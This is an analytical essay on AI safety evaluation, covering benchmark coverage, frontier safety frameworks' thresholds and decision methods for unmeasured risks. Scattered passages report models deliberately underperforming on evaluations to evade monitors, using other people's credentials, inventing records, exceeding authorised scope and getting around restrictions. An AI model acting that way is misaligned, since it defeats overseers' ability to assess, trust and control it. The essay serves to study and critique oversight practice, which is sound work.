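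Rivera and colleagues found that three traits accounted for 77% of the variation between models. They named these traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm based on the questions, but say the names need more checking. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test responses to harmful requests, ranked the models so similarly that they were nearly redundant. Models that did well on them tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. A suite that averages all three therefore counts strictness twice, and the OR-Bench-Hard score then partly cancels it out.

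The same method can make testing much cheaper. Three fixed tests of 25 questions each, less than 2% of the full set, nearly reproduced the models' levels on the three traits. In a similar study from 2026, Spagliardi and colleagues recovered full rankings at less than a fifth of the cost by choosing each new question based on the model's earlier answers. Developers could run such short tests throughout a model's development and might spend the savings on risks that are expensive to test.

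Choosing questions this way can remove ones that matter for release decisions. An efficient test will drop a question that every model fails, because it doesn't help rank them. But if every model gives usable instructions for the same weapon, someone deciding whether to release any of them needs to know that. The method can also find only traits that the original questions touch on. No analysis of these eight benchmarks could uncover a trait such as respect for users' long-term independence if none of the questions depended on it.

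### What narrow tests are good for

Narrow tests make it easier to compare models, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* illustrates. When the company finds that a model misbehaves in some way, such as by exceeding its permissions, it often writes a fixed set of tasks to see whether later models do the same. Because the tasks stay the same, a worse result probably means the new model is worse. OpenAI also monitors models in ordinary use, but there the users and tasks keep changing, which makes models harder to compare.

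OpenAI has some evidence that such tests predict behaviour outside testing. It compared how often models respected warnings in tests and in comparable real work. Models that often reasoned about what was expected of them in a test behaved better in real work than in the tests, which surprised the researchers. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real work, so the scores were a fair guide to which models would misbehave more, though a poor guide to how often. The evidence is a developer's account of its own products and covers only one kind of behaviour.

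A narrow test can also begin with an open-ended search instead of a convenient dataset. OpenAI gives auditor agents a large amount of computing power to look for new kinds of misbehaviour, and they have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records. Staff check these findings and turn some into fixed tests. Anthropic also builds some automated tests from problems found in less structured testing. A risk found this way gets a metric because it occurred, which weakens the link between what benchmarks cover and what is easy to score. But the risk still has to show up in a model's behaviour during a test, so this approach would miss a gradual change in public debate.

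Narrow results can inform larger questions too. The *Gender Shades* audit gave both sides of the face recognition debate facts they would otherwise have lacked. And if a model can't answer basic questions about viruses, testers have less reason to pay for a long trial to see whether it helps novices make one.

### What developers consult and report

The surveys by Yu, Li, Solanke and their colleagues count published benchmarks equally, whether or not developers consult them before a release. Solanke classes only seven of the 195 benchmarks as popular, so many of the others may have little influence on anyone's decisions.

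Developers also use evidence that no survey of public benchmarks includes. OpenAI says that its decisions about training and release draw on much more than scores from fixed tests, including experiments and observations of models at work. Its reports on GPT-6.2 describe tests of whether agents get around restrictions. This is closely related to evading oversight, which Prandi and colleagues found in none of the questions they examined. Developers use their safety frameworks to decide which risks deserve such attention.

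In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Anka Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 183 post-release evaluations, and they interviewed developers. Developers' reporting on social effects was sparse, and it had declined over time in areas such as bias and environmental impact. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but they couldn't fill every gap, because only the developer knows where its training data came from or how it treats the workers who moderate content.

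Developers may run tests they never report, so a missing result doesn't prove that no test was run. The interviews provide better evidence of motive. Developers often gave such disclosures low priority unless a regulation required them or they helped customers adopt a product. Developers might therefore measure some of the missing considerations if a large customer or a regulator asked them to.

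## How frontier safety frameworks choose what to track and judge when a threshold is reached

A developer's safety framework can leave a risk untested even if outside researchers could have measured it well. OpenAI's published rules for choosing which capabilities its framework tracks include a requirement that the company be able to measure the danger.

### Five conditions for tracking a risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides dangerous capabilities into tracked categories, which have capability thresholds and required safeguards, and research categories, which OpenAI studies further. A capability becomes a tracked category only if it creates a risk that meets all five of these conditions:

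1. Plausible: someone can trace how the capability would lead to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
4. Net new: people could not already cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
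5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

Three categories met the conditions in April 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

OpenAI uses "measurable" more strictly than Hubbard, who counts any observation that reduces uncertainty as a measurement. OpenAI wants a test of the model whose results rise and fall with the danger. A capability without such a test can still become a research category, for which OpenAI promises to work out how the harm might happen, develop better tests and publish summaries where feasible. Only tracked categories have thresholds that can halt development, but some research categories also create requirements. For example, if a model reaches a threshold in a tracked category, OpenAI must also report on its safeguards against the model acting harmfully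 on its own.

The other conditions also exclude a lot. Suppose companion chatbots gradually weakened the friendships of 50 million people. This would kill few of them, have no obvious financial cost and take years, so it would probably fail the conditions on severity and immediacy even if OpenAI could measure it. OpenAI defines severity only in deaths, grave injuries and dollars, so a preference for countable things affects the choice of risks through this condition too. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms.

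### Why nuclear weapons became a research category

The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, tracked nuclear and radiological threats together with biological and chemical ones. In 2025 OpenAI moved the nuclear and radiological threats to a research category. It explained that much of the expertise needed to build a working nuclear weapon is secret, and that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". It also mentioned physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material.

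Nuclear weapons clearly meet the severity condition, so OpenAI's decision not to track them is the best evidence that measurability affects what it tracks. Physical barriers are a separate reason for that decision, since a terrorist without uranium gains little from a model's advice, but these barriers don't make the model's knowledge harder to test.

A government with access to secret weapons information can test whether a model knows it. Since 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has worked with Anthropic to examine what Anthropic's models know. OpenAI also plans to consult American national security officials. In the meantime, it tests whether its models refuse dangerous requests about weapons. These tests are worth doing, but they measure a safeguard rather than what the models are capable of.

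### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion is harder to explain by measurability. The 2023 version of its framework tracked persuasion and set a Critical threshold, the highest level, for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI had also been scoring its models for persuasion. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), recent models had already reached "medium" risk when the company stopped tracking it.

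In the 2025 framework, persuasion is neither a tracked nor a research category. OpenAI's reasons are that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", such as labels that show where an image came from. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that the company will handle the risk by restricting political campaigning with its tools and investigating influence operations. Neither document says that persuasion is too hard to measure.

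Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the clearer categories in OpenAI's new framework and its attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, were concerned. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but argued that OpenAI should still do its part. He wanted OpenAI to restore persuasion at least as a research category.

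That objection is fair, because the two kinds of response can be used together. Society also has to prepare for pandemics, and OpenAI still tests whether its models could help start one. OpenAI's argument about severity is better. A persuasive model would have to do enormous damage to meet the definition, and many steps separate a changed opinion from thousands of deaths. But the decision then depends on a definition that excludes, for example, an election decided by manipulation in which nobody dies.

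### How others treat manipulation

Google DeepMind made the opposite choice five months later, in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and so cause severe harm. Both companies had the same research available, so they probably disagreed about which harms belong in a framework rather than about what can be measured.

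The EU's code of practice leaves companies less choice. It names four risks that every company that signs it must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. Companies must set measurable tiers for these four, but may set a different kind of limit for any other risk if tiers don't suit it.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets such legal duties. The severe risks in this framework include an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, a much lower bar than in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also lists manipulation again, but describes no tiers for it, while cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control have three each. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring how people use a model after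 release may work better than testing the model beforehand.

The document is a public summary, so OpenAI may have told regulators more. The rule that tiers must be measurable has at least forced the company to address the risk, but it has not yet led to a public measure of that risk. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its decisions about the most serious risks.

### Whether anyone can measure persuasion

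Researchers outside the companies have measured persuasion directly. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in Britain with almost 77,000 people, who discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. They asked participants to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and compared the ratings of those who had talked with a persuasive model to those of a control group. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more so. The methods that increased persuasion most also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

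Hackenburg and colleagues followed this in June 2026 with *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A donation is better evidence of persuasion than a self-reported rating, because people may report a change of mind that they would never act on.

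These studies show that a developer could set a threshold for persuasion, such as a model outperforming the best professionals, but not that this capability closely tracks severe harm. Giving a few dollars to a charity after one conversation is very different from joining a riot, and people outside an experiment can ignore a chatbot or hear the other side. OpenAI didn't argue that the link to severe harm is unmeasured, though it reasonably could have.

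Such experiments also need thousands of human participants, so a developer would struggle to repeat them for every new model. It could run one each year, or when a cheaper test suggests that a model is much more persuasive than the last one.

### The case for tracking only what can be tested

The best defence of the measurability condition is that a threshold nobody can test can't bind a company. Suppose a framework required OpenAI to stop if a model "seriously undermines public trust". OpenAI could deny that a model had done so, its critics could claim that one had, and neither could prove the other wrong. The rule would look stricter than it was. A company that breaks a narrow rule about biological weapons at least risks embarrassment.

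A framework can partly avoid this problem by putting the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI says in its 2026 framework that it has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed because it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. But this rule works only if testers have a way to show that a model is safe enough. If a risk had no test at all, the developer could never rule it out and would have to treat every model as dangerous.

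A company can still commit to actions that don't depend on a measurement. It could promise to consult outside experts on manipulation before each major release, or to publish its reasons for going ahead. Anyone could check whether it had done so. The defence therefore supports leaving untestable risks out of the list of thresholds, but not out of the framework.

### How a test score becomes a finding

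Even for a tracked risk, a test score doesn't determine whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI uses two kinds of evidence. *Scalable evaluations* are automated tests of proxies. For each test, OpenAI chooses in advance a score that indicates a model may have reached the threshold. *Deep dives* are slower checks, such as attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by an outside organisation. OpenAI uses them to check that the automated tests measure the right things.

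The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group makes what the framework calls a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how reliable the tests were. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't, or ask for a deep dive. It also advises on whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

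This procedure leaves more room for judgement after a high score than after a low one. If the automated tests stay below their chosen scores, the group may conclude that the model isn't dangerous and recommend nothing further. OpenAI aims for tests with high recall, meaning that they flag most dangerous models, and high precision, meaning that most models they flag are dangerous. If 10 out of 100 models have crossed a threshold, and a test flags 20 models, including 9 of those 10, its recall is 90% and its precision is 45%. Experts can review the 20 flagged models and clear the 11 false alarms, but they may never review the one dangerous model that the test missed.

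Applying the thresholds also requires judgement because of how they are worded. For AI research, a model reaches OpenAI's High level when its effect is like giving every researcher at the company "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. No program can score that effect directly. A risk can meet the measurability condition if it has useful proxies, but people still have to decide whether the proxy results show that a model has reached the threshold.

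A model may also be able to hide what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with its model GPT-6 Astra, reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors noticing. OpenAI found no sign that Astra broke its safety rules more often than its predecessor. But if a model can do badly on purpose, a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks the capability being tested.

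### Anthropic's move from thresholds to risk reports

Anthropic changed its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2026 because the capability thresholds had become too hard to apply. Under earlier versions, if a model reached a threshold, Anthropic had to have a specified set of safeguards in place or pause.

Models approached the thresholds without clearly crossing them, which Anthropic called a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, for example, its models did well enough on quick tests that it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good evidence that the risk was high. In May 2025 it had given Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. A developer can resolve the ambiguity that way once or twice with moderate effort, but doing so becomes much harder when the next set of safeguards would take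 years to build.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, relies instead on regular risk reports. In these, Anthropic describes its models' capabilities, how they could cause harm and its safeguards, and argues that the overall risk is acceptable. A report can include evidence that a yes-or-no threshold would leave out, such as how criminals actually use a model. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of planned safety work.

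The new policy also dropped Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This change was separate from the move to risk reports, since Anthropic could have kept the pledge and used the reports to decide when it applied. Because the two changes were made together, it is easy to attribute the dropped pledge entirely to the vagueness of the tests, when competition was also a reason.

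Chris Painter, the policy director at METR, told Time magazine that he welcomed the emphasis on transparent reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. If each new model adds a little risk and each report compares it mainly with the previous model, every step may look acceptable even if nobody would have agreed to all of them at the start. A fixed threshold guards against this only if testers can tell when a model has crossed it.

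### Asking staff whether a model could do their jobs

Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold can depend heavily on opinion, as it did for automated AI research at Anthropic. One of the company's old thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher there who works remotely. Its automated tests had largely stopped helping because new models scored near the top on most of them, so Anthropic asked its own staff for their judgment.

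Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Most were among the heaviest users of the company's programming tool. None thought the model could completely automate the job of an entry-level researcher, although the median respondent estimated that it had doubled their own productivity. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. None thought so, and Anthropic relied mainly on this survey to conclude that the model was below the threshold.

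The employees knew the work and had used the model for it, which is an advantage over most benchmarks. But there were only 16 of them. If they were a random sample of staff and answered independently, zero yes answers would still be consistent, at the 95% level, with up to 17% of all staff thinking yes, since $0.83^{16} \approx 0.05$. They also worked for the company whose product would face stricter rules if they said yes, and many presumably owned shares in it. People who use a tool most may overrate it, or may notice its faults more than others do. An anonymous survey that included a few outside researchers who had used the model would have been more convincing.

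Anthropic's later test is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, so that two years of advances take one. This is closer to what people fear, because a company could replace many junior researchers without speeding up its research much. The test is also demanding. If programming takes up half the time in a research project and a model does it four times as fast, the project takes $0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625$ of the original time and runs 1.6 times as fast. Even if programming took no time, the pace would only double.

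OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research is higher still. A model can reach it by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. Both tests can use records of actual progress, which outsiders could examine if companies released them. But progress can also speed up because a company buys more chips or hires more people, so someone must still judge how much of the speedup is due to AI. A test based on several months of progress also confirms the danger only after it has arrived. OpenAI partly allows for this by also counting a superhuman research agent as reaching the threshold, even if progress hasn't sped up yet.

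### How OpenAI judged Astra

OpenAI's decisions about Astra show how judgement affected the application of a written threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI must then halt further development of the model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

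On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was at this level. It based this on expert assessments and a few days of preliminary tests. It paused the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the evidence grew stronger over the next few weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI worried about contamination, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a well-protected browser and an operating system, and it built working attacks on both. On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had reached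 the Critical level.

Because the experts tested real, protected systems, their work was more relevant than the perfect benchmark score, which didn't settle whether Astra had crossed the threshold. But the published examples cover one browser and one operating system, while the threshold refers to "many" systems. OpenAI could have argued on that basis that Astra hadn't crossed it, so its judgement was stricter than the most literal reading of its published evidence.

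OpenAI's response to the finding is harder to call strict. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in one kind of training and a longer delay to its largest planned run. Other work on Astra continued under stronger controls. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and released the model on 3 September, two days after confirming the Critical level. In 2025 it had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. In August it promised the framework would "evolve", and in September its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered some early guidelines for documenting risks. By early December, OpenAI had not published a third version of the framework.

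OpenAI may well have followed the rule by specifying adequate safeguards in its internal documents, but outsiders can't easily tell. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the published figures don't show what is sufficient. In a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, a large improvement on its predecessor's 59%, but 8.5% still got past this layer of protection. OpenAI had further layers, including programs that detect misuse, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features at first. OpenAI used its own judgement to decide whether these protections were enough for its product.

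### Two models that companies held back

In two other cases in 2026, companies were more cautious than any published score required. In April, Anthropic chose not to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access to selected companies and organisations that could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction. The decision took account of whether defenders would have time to fix their software before attackers got a similar tool, which a test of hacking ability doesn't measure.

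OpenAI's case concerned the model's behaviour more than its abilities. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the October release of an updated version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's framework calls for the company to set a level of effectiveness for each safeguard, but it doesn't specify how often a model may exceed its permissions before it is unfit for release. A company more willing to accept risk might have released the same model with closer monitoring.

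These decisions make it hard to argue that judgement is only a way to avoid strict rules. But companies like to publicise such decisions. If a committee decided that a worrying score came from a flawed test and released the model, the public might never hear about it. The known cases therefore probably make judgement look more cautious than it is.

Some commitments also became looser because they now depend on the companies' judgement. Anthropic's new conditions for a pause depend on its view of its competitors, and OpenAI's framework lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, publicly acknowledge the change to its safeguards, find that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Those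 conditions are reasonable, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

Judgement made nearly all the decisions in these cases harder to check, though the cases don't show that it made them consistently stricter or looser. A reader can compare a score with a threshold, but can't repeat a committee's discussion or know how the committee would have reacted to slightly worse results. Even who is responsible for the judgement can be disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026, which OpenAI denied.

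### Outside assessors and a proposed common number

OpenAI has since let outsiders examine some of its work. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026, including METR, Transluce and Apollo Research. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Thezvi welcomes the arrangement but points out that it doesn't give assessors the same access as employees, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

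OpenAI's leaders have also proposed going back to a number. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies agree on limits based on *perplexity* and other measurements. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to each piece of text that actually comes next, its log-perplexity over $N$ pieces is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

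*OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives values from OpenAI's own test data of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. Lower values mean better predictions. Assuming natural logarithms, a model with value $L$ typically gave the correct continuation a probability of $e^{-L}$, which is about 37%, 40% and 47% for the three models. Pachocki expects further major capabilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50%.

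Developers can easily calculate perplexity for any language model, and it changes smoothly as models improve. A shared perplexity limit might help with Painter's worry, since it would mark a point in a gradual rise in capability. But Pachocki concedes that companies use different test data, that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to particular tasks, and that letting a model reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do to a computer network. OpenAI's figures also come from its own private code, which outsiders can't use to check them.

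Pachocki wants companies to stop at the limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. These questions are now settled by holistic judgement, and a numerical limit on its own would not settle when companies may resume.

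OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls perplexity, used with other evaluations, the most promising basis for shared thresholds. OpenAI doesn't claim that perplexity could settle how capable AI should become. The paper says that how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence is a question that "society must answer", but it proposes no procedure for answering it.

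## Ways to put unmeasured considerations into an analysis

Regulators, doctors and engineers already have procedures for making decisions when some important considerations have no score. A company could combine several of these procedures in one decision. Experts or the public would still have to make the judgements that the procedures require.

### List the considerations before choosing metrics

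The easiest method is to write down everything that bears on the decision before looking at which tests are available. A company planning a companion chatbot would ask who will use it, who else it will affect, what could go wrong, what people might object to even if nothing went wrong, and whether the company could undo the effects. It would then look for a metric for each item. An item without a metric would stay on the list, marked "not measured", with a sentence on which option it probably favours. The company would publish the whole list with the scores.

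People are bad at making such lists. In *Generating Objectives* (2008), Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Ralph Keeney asked people to list their objectives for a decision that mattered to them, such as choosing an internship, and then showed them a longer list. People had left out nearly half of the objectives they now recognised as relevant, and they rated the missing ones almost as important as the ones they had written down. A company should therefore have several people write lists separately, and compare the result with lists from outside the company.

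Writing the list first also makes it harder to adjust the criteria to suit a favourite option, as people did when choosing between a male and a female candidate for police chief. But a company that doesn't want to know the answer can still bury users' autonomy among forty trivial items. Only about a third of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed came with even a statement of what they left out. Apollo Research's reports from its work at OpenAI will also include the questions it couldn't assess, according to thezvi.

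### Settle vetoes before comparing scores

Some items on the list may be reasons to reject an option whatever its other merits. The company should settle these first by writing each one as a yes-or-no question, naming who will answer it, and dropping any option that fails. It then compares scores only among the remaining options. For example, if the companion company had a rule against products that take over their users' choices, and judged that the new model did so, it would reject the model without needing to know its cost.

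The order matters because people who see the scores first may be tempted to soften a veto that would rule out the top scorer.

This method needs someone with the authority to say no, and a rule precise enough to apply. It fails when the rule is too rigid. The Delaney clause, part of a 1958 American law, banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban saccharin because high doses had caused bladder tumours in rats. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and many people with diabetes relied on it. Congress blocked the ban within months.

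A veto in effect gives one consideration unlimited weight, so a company should use few of them. It also has to decide in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear. For example, if the company drops an option only when someone proves that the option takes over users' choices, the veto will rarely apply, because nobody has a metric for taking over users' choices.

### Break-even analysis

Unmeasured considerations that aren't vetoes still have to count. Break-even analysis lets an analyst include them without first deciding exactly how much they are worth. The analyst works out how much they would have to be worth to change the decision, then judges whether they are plausibly worth that much.

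American regulators use the method for benefits they can't value. Circular A-4 is the White House Office of Management and Budget's guidance to federal agencies on analysing regulations. Under the 2003 version, when a rule has important unquantified benefits, the agency should work out how small their value could be before the rule's net benefits fell to zero. If a rule costs $C$ and its measured benefits are $M$, the unmeasured benefits must be worth at least $C - M$ for the rule to break even.

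The 2003 version of Circular A-4 is in force again. It had guided agencies for 20 years when the office proposed to revise it (Hay and Xie, 2023, *Circular A-4*). The revised version applied to newly proposed rules from 1 March 2024, but *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the office rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the old one. Dudley also gives February, while Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, gives January, probably because President Trump ordered the change on the last day of that month.

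The US Department of Justice used break-even analysis in 2012 for a rule to reduce sexual abuse in prisons. The rule would cost about $470 million a year. The department could estimate what preventing one case was worth, but not how many cases the rule would prevent, so it calculated how many the rule would have to prevent to pay for itself. The answer was fewer than 2,000 of roughly 200,000 cases a year, or less than 1%. The department did not try to price human dignity, so the calculation leaves it out. Someone who doubted that the rule would work well could still accept that it would probably prevent that many cases.

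In the companion example, the new model (A) averages 0.857 on the measured considerations and the current one (B) averages 0.543. On the unmeasured ones they average 0.2 and 0.8. Let $w$ be the total weight of the measured group, with the proportions inside each group unchanged. Option A wins only if

$$0.314\,w > 0.6\,(1-w)$$

which means that $w$ must exceed about 0.66. The original weights put it at 0.35. Members of a committee who would put it anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 can therefore stop arguing about the exact figure and keep the current model.

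The company can also leave the unmeasured considerations unscored and calculate how much worse A would have to be on them to lose its overall lead. With the original weights, A's lead on the measured group puts it 0.11 ahead in the weighted total. The unmeasured considerations have a combined weight of 0.65, so A would lose this lead if it trailed on them by an average of more than 0.11/0.65, or about 0.17. The committee then has to judge only whether A is worse by more than this for autonomy, relationships and reversibility taken together.

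Break-even analysis doesn't settle a decision when reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point. If some members would put $w$ at 0.5 and others at 0.8, they have only found out where they disagree. An agency that wants its rule to pass can also just assert that the unmeasured benefits are large enough. The Department of Justice's case was persuasive because its break-even point was only 1%.

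### Multi-criteria decision analysis

When a company has many options, or several considerations that pull in different directions, a single break-even point is harder to interpret. Multi-criteria decision analysis puts all the considerations on a common scale without turning them into money. The analyst scores each option on each criterion, weights the criteria, adds up the results, and then varies the scores and weights to see whether the winner changes. In symbols, the value of option $a$ is

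$$V(a) = \sum_i w_i\,v_i(a), \qquad v_i(a) = \frac{x_i(a) - \text{worst}_i}{\text{best}_i - \text{worst}_i}$$

where $x_i(a)$ is the option's raw level on criterion $i$, and $v_i(a)$ is that level rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The table for the companion chatbot was a simple analysis of this kind, but its weights had no stated basis. *Swing weighting* is a way to derive them. Committee members imagine a product with the worst level on every criterion and choose the criterion they would most want to raise to its best level. They give that improvement, or swing, 100 points and rate the others against it. Suppose they give autonomy 100 points, relationships and reversibility 80 each, refusals 60, and task success and cost 40 each. Dividing each score by the total of 400 gives exactly the weights in the example.

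People often ask whether cost matters more than autonomy without specifying the swings, but the answer depends on how much of each is at stake. Suppose the options cost between $2 million and $10 million a year, and the committee gives this swing a weight of 0.20. Each million saved is then worth 0.20/8 = 0.025. If the most expensive option drops out, and the remaining ones cost between $2 million and $4 million, rescaling the scores but keeping the weight at 0.20 makes each million worth 0.20/2 = 0.10. Each million now counts four times as much, although nobody has changed their mind about the importance of money. To prevent this, the analyst should cut the weight to 0.05 and then rescale all the weights to sum to 1.

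The last step is a sensitivity test. If the committee drops any one of the three unmeasured considerations from the companion example, the current model still wins. The new model wins only if the committee drops both autonomy and reversibility, whether or not it also drops relationships. A member who supports the new model would therefore have to argue for ignoring both autonomy and reversibility.

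The method has weaknesses. A committee that lists autonomy, independence and free choice as separate criteria counts nearly the same thing three times. If the scores are added up, a low enough price can make up for any loss of autonomy, which is why vetoes should come first. The scores for unmeasured criteria are also only as reliable as the judgment of the people who give them.

In 2010 the British psychiatrist David Nutt and two colleagues published a well-known example in *The Lancet*. A group of experts scored 20 drugs on 16 kinds of harm to users and to others, and used swing weighting to combine the scores. Alcohol came first with 72 points out of 100, ahead of heroin with 55. Critics objected that alcohol does so much harm partly because it is legal and widely used, so a ranking of harms couldn't show which drugs a government should ban.

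### How a medical panel decided about remdesivir

Doctors who write guidelines face a similar mixture of measured and unmeasured considerations. Many of them set these out in an evidence-to-decision table instead of adding them up. The table comes from GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence and making recommendations. *GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) frameworks* (Alonso-Coello, Schünemann and colleagues, 2016) introduced it, and a second article under the same title (Alonso-Coello, Oxman and colleagues, 2016) applied it to clinical guidelines. A panel formulates the question, assesses the options and then draws conclusions. For each criterion, it records the research evidence, any other considerations and its own judgement. The criteria include the size of the benefits and harms, how certain the evidence is, how patients value the outcomes, cost, equity, acceptability and feasibility.

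In November 2020 a World Health Organization panel used GRADE to decide whether hospitals should give the antiviral drug remdesivir to patients with COVID-19. A simplified version of its reasoning looks like this:

| Criterion | What the panel knew | What it judged |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on deaths | In four trials with 7,333 patients, an estimated 10 fewer deaths per 1,000, but anything from 29 fewer to 11 more was plausible | Possibly no effect |
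| Certainty | Wide ranges for the main outcomes | Low |
| Patients' values | No good studies, so members relied on their own views | Most patients would be reluctant to take a drug with such uncertain benefits |
| Cost, acceptability, feasibility and equity | No cost-effectiveness study, limited world supply, and only an intravenous form | Using it could draw attention and resources away from better treatments, such as corticosteroids |

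The panel made a *conditional* recommendation against remdesivir, which means that it expected some well-informed patients to choose differently. The best estimate of the drug's effect on deaths was slightly favourable, so a panel that looked only at that number might have recommended it. The American drug regulator had approved it four weeks earlier, relying partly on a trial in which patients who took it recovered in a median of 10 days instead of 15. A table like this doesn't determine the decision, but someone who disagrees with the panel can find which row they disagree about. The panel changed its advice in 2022, when a new trial suggested that the drug kept high-risk patients with milder illness out of hospital.

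The row on patients' values contained a guess by the panel, which is a common weakness. Panels also sometimes sound more confident than their tables justify. A review of the World Health Organization's guidelines from 2007 to 2012 found that more than half of the strong recommendations were based on evidence of low or very low certainty. But *The GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) framework*, which covers public-health decisions, accepts that decision-makers often have to act on poor evidence and recommends monitoring what happens afterwards.

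A release committee could use the same table for a companion chatbot. For autonomy, it would leave the evidence column blank but still have to fill in the judgement. However, members may pay more attention to the rows with figures, as people did in the experiments on quantification fixation.

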